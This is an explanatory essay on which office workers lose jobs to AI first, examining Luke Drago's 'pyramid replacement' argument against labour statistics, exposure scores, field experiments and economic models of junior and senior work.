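# Which workers lose their jobs to AI first, and whether competition forces companies to reorganise around it

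## What counts as losing a job to AI, and how are large companies layered?

Job displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) is the loss of paid work that follows when an employer uses AI for tasks that people used to do. Economists have studied it closely since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. Much of the argument is about the order in which displacement happens. The essayist Luke Drago, in *AGI and the Corporate Pyramid*, predicts that large office employers will stop hiring juniors and then automate upwards, one layer of staff at a time. Drago calls this pyramid replacement, and expects competition to push reluctant companies into following their rivals. Testing these predictions requires defining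 a layer and deciding which events count as losing a job to AI.

### The layers of a large office employer

Drago is writing about firms with more than about 500 employees, most of whom do ordinary office work. A layer is one level in such a firm's chain of command. The largest layer is junior workers, who hold entry-level posts. A first-year analyst at a bank or a consultancy might spend the day collecting figures, formatting slides, checking documents and writing up meetings. Middle managers divide the work among the juniors, check what comes back, deal with clients and other departments, and help decide whom the firm hires and promotes. A few executives set budgets and strategy and answer to the board for the results.

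When someone near the top retires or takes another job, the firm usually promotes a person from the layer below. It fills the gap this leaves in the same way, and so on down to the bottom layer, where it recruits from outside. Large employers therefore hold career fairs, take interns and hire a new group of graduates every year. These recruits are cheap to employ, and they supply the firm's managers ten years later. Drago notes that they get the simplest and dullest work, and that by doing it they learn how the company runs, so that they can manage others later.

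Suppose, for example, that a firm has 600 juniors, 300 middle managers and 100 senior staff. In one year 10 senior people leave, and the firm promotes 10 middle managers to replace them. Another 40 middle managers leave the firm, so it promotes 50 juniors to fill the gaps in the middle layer. If 100 juniors also leave, the firm must hire 150 people at the bottom to stay the same size. If it hires only 75, it ends the year with 525 juniors, an eighth fewer than before, without having dismissed anyone.

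### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as matching an invoice to an order. A job is the set of tasks one employer gives one person, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs across many employers, such as accountant or paralegal. Most research on AI and work starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study in the field, uses a version with 19,265 tasks and 1,016 occupations. In that version, the tasks of gambling cage workers include cashing checks and processing credit card advances for patrons.

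An employer can automate a task and keep the job. Suppose four people each spend half their time drafting reports, and AI halves the drafting time, saving each of them a quarter of the working week. The employer could now get the same output from three people, or a third more output from four. The choice depends largely on how many more reports customers want once reports are cheaper. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, add that new technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines. The net effect on employment depends on how these gains compare with the work machines take over.

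The tasks within a job can also depend on one another. In a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, employment may change only once AI can do every task in the job, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If that is right, a job that is 80% automatable may be fairly safe until AI can do the remaining 20%, and then suddenly be at high risk.

### How AI can cost someone work

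An employer that needs fewer people because of AI can lay some of them off. It can also leave posts empty when people resign or retire, or cancel posts it had planned to create. Sometimes it reorganises a whole function. For example, a company might have an AI system process its supplier invoices, close the invoicing team, move some of the clerks to other departments, dismiss the rest, and end its contract with an outside firm that handled the overflow.

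Layoff counts include only part of this. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* defines a separation as any departure from an employer's payroll. Separations are divided into layoffs and discharges, which the employer initiates; quits, which the worker initiates; and other separations, such as retirements and deaths. The Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) puts separations in October 2026 at 5.2 million, made up of 3.3 million quits, 1.6 million layoffs and discharges, and 334,000 other separations. When an employer leaves a post empty after a resignation, the survey counts the departure as a quit, the same as any other resignation.

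A post that nobody advertises is even harder to trace in the statistics. The Bureau counts a job opening only if the post exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the workplace. The graduate who would have filled the post never joined the payroll, so there is no separation either. There is one fewer hire than there would have been, but nobody can tell from a total of 5.4 million hires in October which ones employers decided against. Unemployment figures may not help much because, as Anthropic points out, many young people looking for a first job have no previous occupation for a survey to record, and some stop looking for work altogether.

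In the invoicing example, the Bureau would count the dismissed clerks under layoffs and discharges. It would not count clerks who moved to another department in the same workplace, and any job losses at the outside firm would appear in that firm's figures. The layoff total also includes many events unrelated to AI, such as firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal contracts.

These gaps matter because the change seems to have started with hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of several million US workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them rather than because more of them are leaving or losing their jobs. A study of layoffs alone would miss most of this.

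### Exposure, adoption and two kinds of use

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The most widely used scores are those of Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model judged whether a language model could at least halve the time that a task takes without lowering the quality of the result. A task got the rating E1 if the model could do this through an ordinary chat window, E2 if someone would first have to build extra software around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. For an occupation's main score, the researchers counted E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half:

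exposure = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks

For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, two rated E1, four E2 and four E0, has an exposure of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. The score would be 0.2 if the E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.6 if they counted in full.

On the main score, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with an exposure of at least 10%, and 19% are in occupations where it is over half. The second figure depends heavily on the weight given to E2 tasks. Using the human ratings, it ranges from 3% if E2 tasks count for nothing to 49% if they count in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4's ratings and got a range of 5.5 million to 74.1 million workers. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it expresses how much credit to give to software that does not exist yet.

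The scores are also getting old. As Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores*, the scores describe what models could do in early 2023, yet researchers and policymakers still rely on them. When another team put the same questions to three newer models, average exposure varied by a factor of 3.6 across the models. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models re-rate the tasks using news reports, research and workplace descriptions, then adjusted the results to better reflect actual use of Claude. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

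Occupation scores are also a poor guide to layers. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) rated how feasible it is to train AI for each task by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. On a scale of 0 to 100, mid-level posts averaged 42.9, entry-level posts 37.0 and executive posts 34.2. But every post received the score of its occupation, so a trainee accountant and a head of accounts have the same score. The averages therefore reflect which occupations have many mid-level posts, and we can't use them to tell whether a junior's work is easier to automate than the boss's.

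Adoption is a firm's actual use of AI, which researchers measure through surveys, job postings or spending. It can lag far behind exposure. In March 2026, Anthropic made a related comparison between the tasks language models could speed up and those people used Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% and Claude's coverage was 33%. Actual use of AI is probably higher than 33%, because that figure leaves out other companies' models and gives half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person. Still, some of the gap is real. For instance, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. Legal limits, specialised software and the need for a person to check the result can all stop people from using AI for tasks it could speed up.

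Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish automation use, where AI does a task in a worker's place, from complementary use, where it helps a worker do the task. Using AI to read a document and enter the figures in a database without a clerk typing anything is automation use. Using GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines of code that a programmer accepts or rejects, is complementary use. The exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues do not separate the two. Complementary use can also reduce the number of jobs. If Copilot lets three programmers do the work of four, the employer may decide not to replace the fourth when that person leaves.

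### Three meanings of "first"

The workers who lose their jobs "first" may be the group that loses jobs earliest, the group that loses the largest share of its jobs, or the people least able to find other work. These may be different people. Suppose the firm with 600 juniors hires 75 fewer of them than usual one year and cuts 90 of its 300 middle-management posts the next. Juniors are affected earliest, but middle managers lose a larger share of their jobs (30% against 12.5%). If the firm cuts a 60-year-old secretary's post a year later, that secretary may have the most trouble finding other work.

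Payroll data suggest that young workers are affected first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers, though they stress that the figures do not prove that AI caused the pattern.

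A large share of a small occupation may be few people. Manning and Aguirre list 53,000 interpreters and translators in the United States, with an exposure of 82%, and 2.5 million general office clerks, with an exposure of 50%. If employers cut half of all interpreting and translating jobs, about 27,000 people would be out of work, compared with 125,000 if they cut 5% of office clerk jobs.

Manning and Aguirre built an index of workers' ability to find other work, based on their savings, their age, the density of their local labour markets and how well their skills carry over to other occupations. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are in the bottom quarter of the index. Web designers and secretaries both have high exposure, at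 68% and 59%, but web designers are at the very top of the index, while secretaries score higher than only 14% of US workers.

Official re-employment figures support the claim about age better than the claim about clerks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their post. It includes these losses whether or not AI caused them. Among people who had held the job for at least three years, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 had work again by January 2026, against 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those aged 65 and over. The rate differed little by occupation, at 69.2% for sales and office workers and 65.3% for managers and professionals.

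A secretary may thus find a new job about as often as a manager does and still be worse off, with less savings to live on during the search. The new job may also pay less. Among people who lost a full-time job and found another, only about 49% earned at least as much as before. These figures cover only people who had held their job for at least three years, so they leave out many workers aged 22 to 25 and every graduate who was never hired.

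## Why might AI replace office staff from the bottom up?

Drago starts his explanation with recruitment, because employers can skip a round of hiring far more easily than they can dismiss people. He has in mind AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as researching and writing a market report, with little human help.

Drago marks the original essay as out of date and refers readers to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays. Its second chapter retells the argument in six numbered stages. The events come in nearly the same order, but some of the assumptions differ.

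### The stages of pyramid replacement

In the original essay, the process begins when agents can produce entry-level work for at most half the cost of an employee. Drago imagines a product released in 2030 that is 20% faster and 10% better than any of a firm's analysts. It does one analyst's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs.

Drago thinks a firm that ignores the product will soon lose ground to a rival, and one that dismisses all its analysts at once will suffer from the agents' remaining faults, so most firms will bring the agents in gradually. Once managers see their best juniors doing two, five or ten times as much work, they will hire fewer new ones.

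The next agents work for longer without help and fit into the firm's existing software. When juniors are promoted, the firm leaves most of their old posts empty. This threatens its supply of future managers, but Drago expects executives to conclude that they will soon need few managers anyway.

Layoffs come later, when agents do better work without entry-level staff interrupting them. Executives hesitate at first, mainly because mass dismissals look bad. A recession or a poor quarter gives them a reason to go ahead, and in the most competitive industries they may not wait for one. The entry-level jobs disappear, and the firm starts to need fewer managers too.

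In the last three stages, agents learn to do nearly all the work below executive level. Shareholders demand the savings, rivals are already making similar cuts, and the firm dismisses most of its remaining staff. Only the executives are left, directing many agents. Finally, some boards decide that AI would run the company better than the executives do, because it can follow everything in the business and make decisions faster. Drago calls this last step his most speculative.

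### How a hiring cut shrinks a layer

The effect of a hiring cut builds up over several years. Take a firm with 400 juniors, a quarter of whom leave or win promotion each year. It normally loses 100 and hires 100. If it starts hiring 50 a year instead, the number of juniors follows a simple rule:

juniors next year = 0.75 × juniors this year + 50

The firm has 350 juniors after one year, about 313 after two and 284 after three, which is 29% fewer than it started with, without any layoffs. The decline slows because fewer people leave as the number of juniors falls. It levels off at 200, when the quarter who leave each year match the 50 who are hired. Halving recruitment therefore eventually halves the number of juniors. If the firm stopped hiring, it would have 300 juniors after one year, 169 after three and 95 after five.

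These figures depend on how many juniors leave. If other employers are also hiring less, juniors have fewer places to go and may stay where they are. If only 15% left or were promoted each year and the firm hired 50 a year, it would still have about 374 juniors after three years, and executives who wanted fewer would have to consider layoffs. As AI spreads, firms could therefore go from cutting hiring to dismissing staff, even without a recession.

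A cut in junior hiring can also affect the layer above. Suppose half of the people who leave the junior layer each year are promoted. The firm promotes 50 in the first year, 44 in the second and 39 in the third, and the number eventually falls to 25. Unless the firm promotes a larger share of its juniors or recruits managers from outside, the middle layer will shrink too, even if AI does none of the managers' work.

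### Assumptions and barriers

Drago limits the argument to large office employers because he thinks they are the most exposed. Small businesses have less clearly defined jobs, robots capable of manual work are further off, and governments find it hard to dismiss staff. He calls his threshold of 500 employees somewhat arbitrary. The argument depends on the firm having many juniors and progressively fewer people above them.

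Drago also assumes that AI progresses gradually. The first agents work at about the speed of one employee, but without breaks. They make occasional mistakes, and someone has to steer them. Later agents need less steering, until software can do the vast majority of office tasks. If the first agents could do every job in the company, he says, the process could go much faster. There would also be less reason for it to move up one layer at a time.

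The cost of steering affects when the first stage begins. Suppose an analyst costs $80,000 a year, an agent costs $10,000, and a manager who costs $150,000 spends a tenth of the week steering the agent. The manager's time adds $15,000, bringing the agent's total cost to $25,000, well under half the analyst's. If steering takes a fifth of the manager's week, the total rises to $40,000, exactly half. An agent that needs more steering than that would miss Drago's threshold, even though the software itself costs only $10,000.

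Drago concedes that the process could be slower because of regulation, trade unions, sceptical investors or executives, high costs, limits on the use of AI, weak competition, or the absence of a recession. He expects AI to automate software engineering sooner than some kinds of corporate sales, so he suggests treating each department as a separate pyramid. In some industries, senior staff may keep their jobs for longer because clients value prestige and personal contact. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), he also discussed tacit knowledge, which people gain only by experience, as a barrier to automation.

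Weak competition is an especially important exception, because Drago argues that pressure from rivals makes reluctant firms replace junior staff with AI. A company with loyal customers and few competitors could keep its junior staff for years without contradicting his argument.

### What changed in the later version

Drago and Laine drop the 500-employee threshold, the explicit assumption of gradual progress and the passage about the supply of future managers. They also require the first agents only to work at a "much lower" cost than an employee, rather than at half the cost. The argument now covers more cases, but it is harder to test because they don't say how much lower the cost has to be.

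The later version also explains why AI might affect jobs differently from earlier office technology. When firms bought laptops in the 2000s, they still needed analysts to use them, because nobody could give a laptop an assignment in plain English. In the revised 2030 example, a sceptical chief executive tries the AI system for a year and finds that keeping people involved slows it down and makes the results worse.

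Drago and Laine add that AI will take longer to learn work that involves planning far ahead, and that developers will struggle to train it for work whose quality is hard to judge objectively. If senior jobs contain more of this work, that is a reason to expect juniors to lose their jobs first. They are also more cautious than the original about AI replacing executives. They expect "a small number of firms" to do it, rather than "some", and they hope that long-term planning, taste and local knowledge will keep human chief executives ahead for years. The caption under their last chart, however, refers to "many companies".

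### Forecasts by AI company leaders

The best-known forecast about entry-level office work came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Axios described the steps that Amodei and others feared, in which employers stop creating posts, stop filling vacancies, and then replace staff with AI agents. This is close to Drago's order, but Axios expected employers to make the switch "almost overnight", whereas Drago has them adopt AI slowly. Axios was already asking managers to explain why AI could not do a job before it approved a new post.

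Some forecasts started above the junior level. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2025 that his company would probably have an AI that year capable of working as a mid-level engineer.

Amodei has changed his emphasis several times since. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" in a January 2026 essay and predicted that it would displace less skilled workers before more skilled ones. That resembles pyramid replacement, although skill is not the same as rank, since a highly trained engineer may manage nobody.

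By May, Amodei was more optimistic. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he said if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. He added that companies could do the same work with fewer resources or more work with the same resources. But he also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause unusual disruption.

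In June he returned to the more pessimistic view. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that "significant enduring job loss" may be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He proposed responses including long-term income support. Fortune (2026) reports that he said he gives these warnings so that governments and businesses can prepare.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that AI was unlikely to cause a "jobs apocalypse", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He also admitted to overestimating how quickly AI would eliminate junior office jobs, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *奥特曼承认：高估了AI抢饭碗！黄仁勋：失业论完全搞反了* (2026). However, in October he said that AI would upend jobs and encouraged young workers to start businesses, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’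 in Gen Z*.

Altman has also changed his mind about the last stage of Drago's argument. In October 2025 he said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. In July 2026 he said people do not really want one, because they want to know who makes a company's decisions and whom to hold responsible. If he is right, a board might keep a human chief executive even when AI makes better decisions.

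All these leaders have commercial reasons to sound alarming or reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence about what will happen. Warning of mass job losses suggests that their products are powerful, while reassurance may calm customers, voters and investors. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), attributes the leaders' softer tone partly to planned stock market listings and public hostility to AI, and partly to the fact that employment has not collapsed.

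### Economists who doubt the forecast

Peter McCrory, who works for Amodei as Anthropic's head of economics, is one of the economists who disagree with him. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the US labour market. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He argued that AI's abilities are uneven, that no occupation has all its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its errors.

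This is stronger evidence against a rapid rise in unemployment than against the early stages of Drago's argument, because unemployment figures can miss graduates whom nobody hired. McCrory also noted that hiring of young workers had weakened in jobs highly exposed to AI.

Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, bases his objection on the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Similarly, if AI makes legal work cheaper, clients may buy so much more of it that law firms need more lawyers.

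For employment to grow, demand has to grow faster than productivity. If each lawyer handles ten times as many cases but clients bring only five times as many, firms need half as many lawyers. Even if the total number of lawyers grows, firms may not need first-year lawyers to review documents. Lichtenberg makes this point and adds that markets and workers need time to adjust, which they may not have if the technology changes quickly.

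Slok's own study with Edlich, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), compared occupations in which people use Claude heavily with other occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the heavy-use group after 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. However, junior posts can fall without changing an occupation's total employment if employers hire or keep a larger number of experienced people in it.

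Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) gives a more detailed reason to doubt the size of Amodei's forecast, using an economic model with three scenarios for 2030. In the middle one, AI could do half of all knowledge work, but employers still have people do most of it without AI. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), this would reduce office employment by about 4% and put unemployment at 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI performs nearly a third of all work in the economy, office employment falls by more than 20%, and unemployment reaches nearly 12%. Only this scenario falls within Amodei's range of 10% to 20% unemployment, near the lower end.

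Even the middle scenario may be too pessimistic about office jobs. Some of the economists who reviewed the model questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all, and others thought the extreme scenario was better treated as a thought experiment. The model is also of little use for judging whether AI will replace office staff from the bottom up, because it divides workers by type of occupation and not by rank.

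Other economists have published much gloomier models. Both versions of Drago's argument cite one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI automates more tasks. Korinek is also one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios.

### Claims that data can test

Amodei's forecast has numbers and a deadline, so it will be fairly easy to check. Anthropic's researchers have suggested an earlier warning sign: unemployment doubling from 3% to 6% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, which they estimate they could clearly detect (Fortune, 2026). No such doubling had happened by March 2026.

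Drago gives no dates. He expects AI to reach each layer once it can reliably do most of that layer's work and firms have overcome the barriers to using it. Someone could therefore explain any delay by saying the agents are not good enough yet. But he makes four separate claims about order and cause, and data can count against each.

Testing the claim that juniors lose out first requires comparing them with more senior people in the same occupation, ideally in the same firm. Otherwise a slump in an industry that employs many young people could look like the effect of AI. If firms that adopt AI cut experienced staff or middle managers before juniors, Drago has the order wrong.

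If hiring falls before firing starts, recruitment of juniors should drop while layoffs stay near their usual level. Wake Forest University's *The Real Job Destruction from AI is Hitting Before Careers Can Start* (2026) summarises an article from Yale that describes such a "big freeze" at many firms. But employers also tend to cut recruitment first when sales fall or borrowing becomes expensive. The pattern supports Drago's argument only if it is stronger in work that AI can do than in other work over the same period.

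The prediction that job losses will spread upward will take longest to test, and testing it requires a measure of what AI can do at each layer that does not rely on the job losses themselves. A smaller middle layer would not be enough to confirm it, because hiring fewer juniors can also shrink the middle by leaving fewer people to promote. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes a different outcome, in which the pyramid becomes a diamond with few juniors and many people in the middle. In comments published by IMD, a business school, he warns that this would leave firms short of future leaders. Drago's argument implies that the diamond would be temporary. If firms keep that shape long after AI agents can do most management work, the prediction is wrong.

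Competition is the hardest of the four to isolate, because Drago also names recessions, poor results and shareholder pressure as triggers for layoffs. Any of these could lead a firm without serious rivals to cut staff. A good test would compare similar firms whose rivals adopted AI at different times. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) agrees with Drago about competition, arguing that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to others. But a firm under pressure to adopt AI could keep its staff and compete by producing more, the choice Amodei described in May.

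## Is junior work easier to automate than senior work?

Drago's order of job losses depends on AI learning to do junior work before senior work. Economists who expect the same order often point to the different kinds of knowledge that juniors and seniors use.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the tax rules in an accounting textbook. Tacit knowledge comes only from experience. For example, an accountant who has handled a client's books for ten years may sense that a figure is wrong before finding the error. Language models learn mainly from text, which contains plenty of codified knowledge. New graduates have little else to offer an employer, so AI competes with them more directly than with experienced staff.

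Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the pattern in their payroll data may arise because AI is taking over the procedural, easily checked work that used to justify entry-level posts. They found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that involve codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that involve tacit knowledge.

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis adds that the same task can be the expert part of one job and the routine part of another. Checking a contract against a list of standard clauses may be the most skilled work a new lawyer does and the least skilled work a partner does. If AI takes over the checking, the new lawyer has less to offer and the partner has more time for clients.

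Davis looked for this effect in the wages of 205 US occupations. For each, Davis calculated the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay, and treated a high premium as a sign that the work requires a lot of tacit knowledge. The median premium is 40%, with fast-food cooks under 10% and lawyers and credit analysts over 100%.

Davis then estimated how exposure to AI affects wage growth at different experience premiums, comparing occupations one standard deviation apart in exposure. That is roughly the gap between an average occupation and one more exposed than 84% of the others. With no experience premium, annual wage growth since 2022 was 0.28 percentage points lower in the more exposed occupation. At the median premium there was no clear difference, and at the 90th percentile growth was 0.2 points higher.

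This fits the argument, but the effects are small. Across all 205 occupations, wage growth was about 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend. A high premium may also reflect professional licences or loyal clients. Davis measured wage growth for whole occupations, so the results don't show whether juniors and seniors in the same occupation fared differently.

A more basic objection is that AI can acquire tacit knowledge too. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) treat this as the main difference between AI and earlier software. Conventional programs follow rules that people have to spell out, whereas AI learns from examples, so it can pick up skills that experts cannot explain. A firm can run as many copies of it as its computing power allows. If they are right, experience may protect senior staff only where it leaves few examples for AI to learn from.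 For example, a support centre can store every customer chat, but there may be no record of how a manager persuaded an unhappy client to stay.

### Experiments in which novices gain most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company gave them access in stages to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. The assistant monitored their customer chats and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore.

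With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced solved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

The assistant seems to have spread the habits of the best agents. Less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones, and agents who had used the assistant kept some of their gains during outages.

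Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave randomly chosen support agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. The weakest agents improved most. The top fifth received lower customer ratings, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem. Agents handle several chats at once, and the assistant seems to have led the top agents to spend longer away from each chat.

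Programmers have had similar results. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer, Cui and colleagues studied the introduction of a coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Less experienced developers were more likely to use it, and their productivity rose more.

The payroll data show young workers falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, even though the results above ought to favour them. If AI brings a cheap new recruit close to the level of an expensive veteran, an employer has a reason to hire more recruits.

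Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond warn that their study can't explain what happens to employment, because it covers one company and their data don't include its wages or its overall demand for labour. They think a firm with better novices might hire more of them or develop AI that replaces them. The study also can't show which tasks the firm would stop giving to people, because it looks at people using an AI assistant in their existing jobs.

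### Three effects on the demand for juniors

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, offer a model in which AI makes juniors more productive but still reduces demand for them. A firm's tasks range from simple to complex. Juniors do the simpler ones and seniors do the rest, because seniors' advantage grows with complexity. AI takes over the simplest tasks and makes people faster at the others, with juniors gaining at least as much speed as seniors.

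Suppose a firm's juniors do 100 one-hour tasks. AI takes over 20 of them, which removes 20 hours of the juniors' work. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this the displacement effect. AI also makes the juniors 25% faster at the other 80 tasks. Each now takes 48 minutes, so together they take 64 hours instead of 80. This further loss of 16 hours is the productivity effect.

Because AI has narrowed the gap between juniors and seniors, the firm gives the juniors ten tasks that seniors used to do. These take 48 minutes each and add 8 hours of work, which is the reallocation effect. The juniors end up with 72 hours of work, 28% less than before, even though each of them is more productive. An experiment that measured only their speed would show the 25% gain but not the 20 tasks that AI took over.

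The example assumes that the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as when every report needs one set of charts and one round of checking. A firm that can vary the mix might make more use of whatever its juniors now do faster. In the model, the time that juniors spend on each remaining task changes as follows:

new hours ÷ old hours = ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

Here δ is the juniors' productivity gain, σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task's output for another's, and ρ is (new cost ÷ old cost)^σ, where cost means the firm's cost per unit of output. With δ at 0.25 and σ close to 0, the ratio is 0.8, as in the example. If σ is 2 and costs fall by 10%, the ratio is 0.81 × 1.25, or about 1.01, and juniors spend slightly more time on the task. If costs fall by 20% with σ still at 2, the ratio is 0.8 again, because the firm relies more on the tasks that have become cheapest. Hosseini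 and Lichtinger show that the productivity effect always reduces junior hours when σ is 1 or less.

Of the three effects, only reallocation always benefits juniors. It is large when AI helps juniors much more than seniors, and small when slightly harder tasks require a lot more experience. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign in their data of senior tasks moving into junior posts. Without those ten tasks, the juniors in the example would have only 64 hours of work.

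Hosseini and Lichtinger assume in their model that AI automates only junior tasks. They describe this as a simplification, and support it with data showing that people use Claude more for automation in junior occupations and more for assistance in senior ones. They add that if AI also automates some senior tasks, juniors are still more exposed to displacement as long as junior tasks make up a larger share of those automated. The model explains how juniors could gain from AI in experiments and still lose jobs, but it cannot show that AI automates junior work first.

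### When growing demand saves jobs

The figure of 72 hours also assumes that the firm produces no more than before. Hosseini and Lichtinger hold output fixed, but they acknowledge that AI could help firms grow and so create more work for juniors. In the example, output would have to grow by about 39% (100 ÷ 72 ≈ 1.39) to bring the juniors back to 100 hours, or by 56% without the ten tasks from the seniors.

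Suppose the seniors also started with 100 one-hour tasks, and that AI changes nothing about the 90 they keep. Growth then affects the two groups differently:

| Growth in output | Junior hours | Senior hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 90 | 162 |
| 10% | 79 | 99 | 178 |
| 25% | 90 | 112.5 | 202.5 |
| 39% | 100 | 125 | 225 |

If the firm grows by 25%, it needs slightly more labour than before AI, but juniors still have a tenth less work. The Jevons paradox would then hold for its staff as a whole but not for its juniors.

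Whether output grows enough depends on how far prices fall and how customers respond. If juniors cost $40 an hour and seniors cost $100, the original work cost $14,000. With AI, the work takes 72 junior hours and 90 senior hours, which cost $11,880. If the AI costs $300, the total is $12,180, or 13% less than before. Even if the firm passed on the whole saving, each 1% cut in price would have to raise sales by about 3% for sales to grow by 39%. If the firm kept part of the saving as profit, customers would have to respond even more strongly.

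Customers are most likely to respond this strongly where high prices have kept many people from buying at all. A small business that could never afford a lawyer might start using one for every contract. But a company that needs one audit a year will not buy a second just because audits have become cheaper.

Faster work may also not give companies more to sell. MIT Sloan reports on research on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Tools that suggest code as a developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of finished products did not rise to match. If testing or approval holds up releases, writing code faster may add little to what a company can sell.

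### AI as a worker and AI as an adviser

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, Garicano (2000) argued that firms have layers to make good use of scarce knowledge when it is difficult to match each problem with someone who can solve it. In this arrangement, called a knowledge hierarchy, production workers learn to deal with the most common or easiest problems and pass the harder ones to specialists.

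Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve half of them. A request for help takes up half of an expert's day, so one expert can support four workers. If the expert can solve 90% of all problems, the team of five solves an average of 3.6 a day. Working separately, the four workers would solve 2 and the expert would solve 0.9, a total of 2.9.

Ide and Talamàs add AI to a model of this kind, in which workers do routine work and solvers help with problems the workers cannot handle. Autonomous AI can do either job. AI that is not autonomous can only advise, so a person still has to do the work. The effects also depend on how much the AI knows.

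If autonomous AI knows about as much as a worker, it competes for routine jobs. The best solvers switch to supervising AI, leaving less knowledgeable people to help the remaining human workers. Some of the better workers become solvers. The most knowledgeable people gain because AI lets them apply their expertise cheaply. The least knowledgeable lose because the help they get is weaker, unless the AI is close enough to the solvers' level that these workers' larger share of the firm's income makes up for it.

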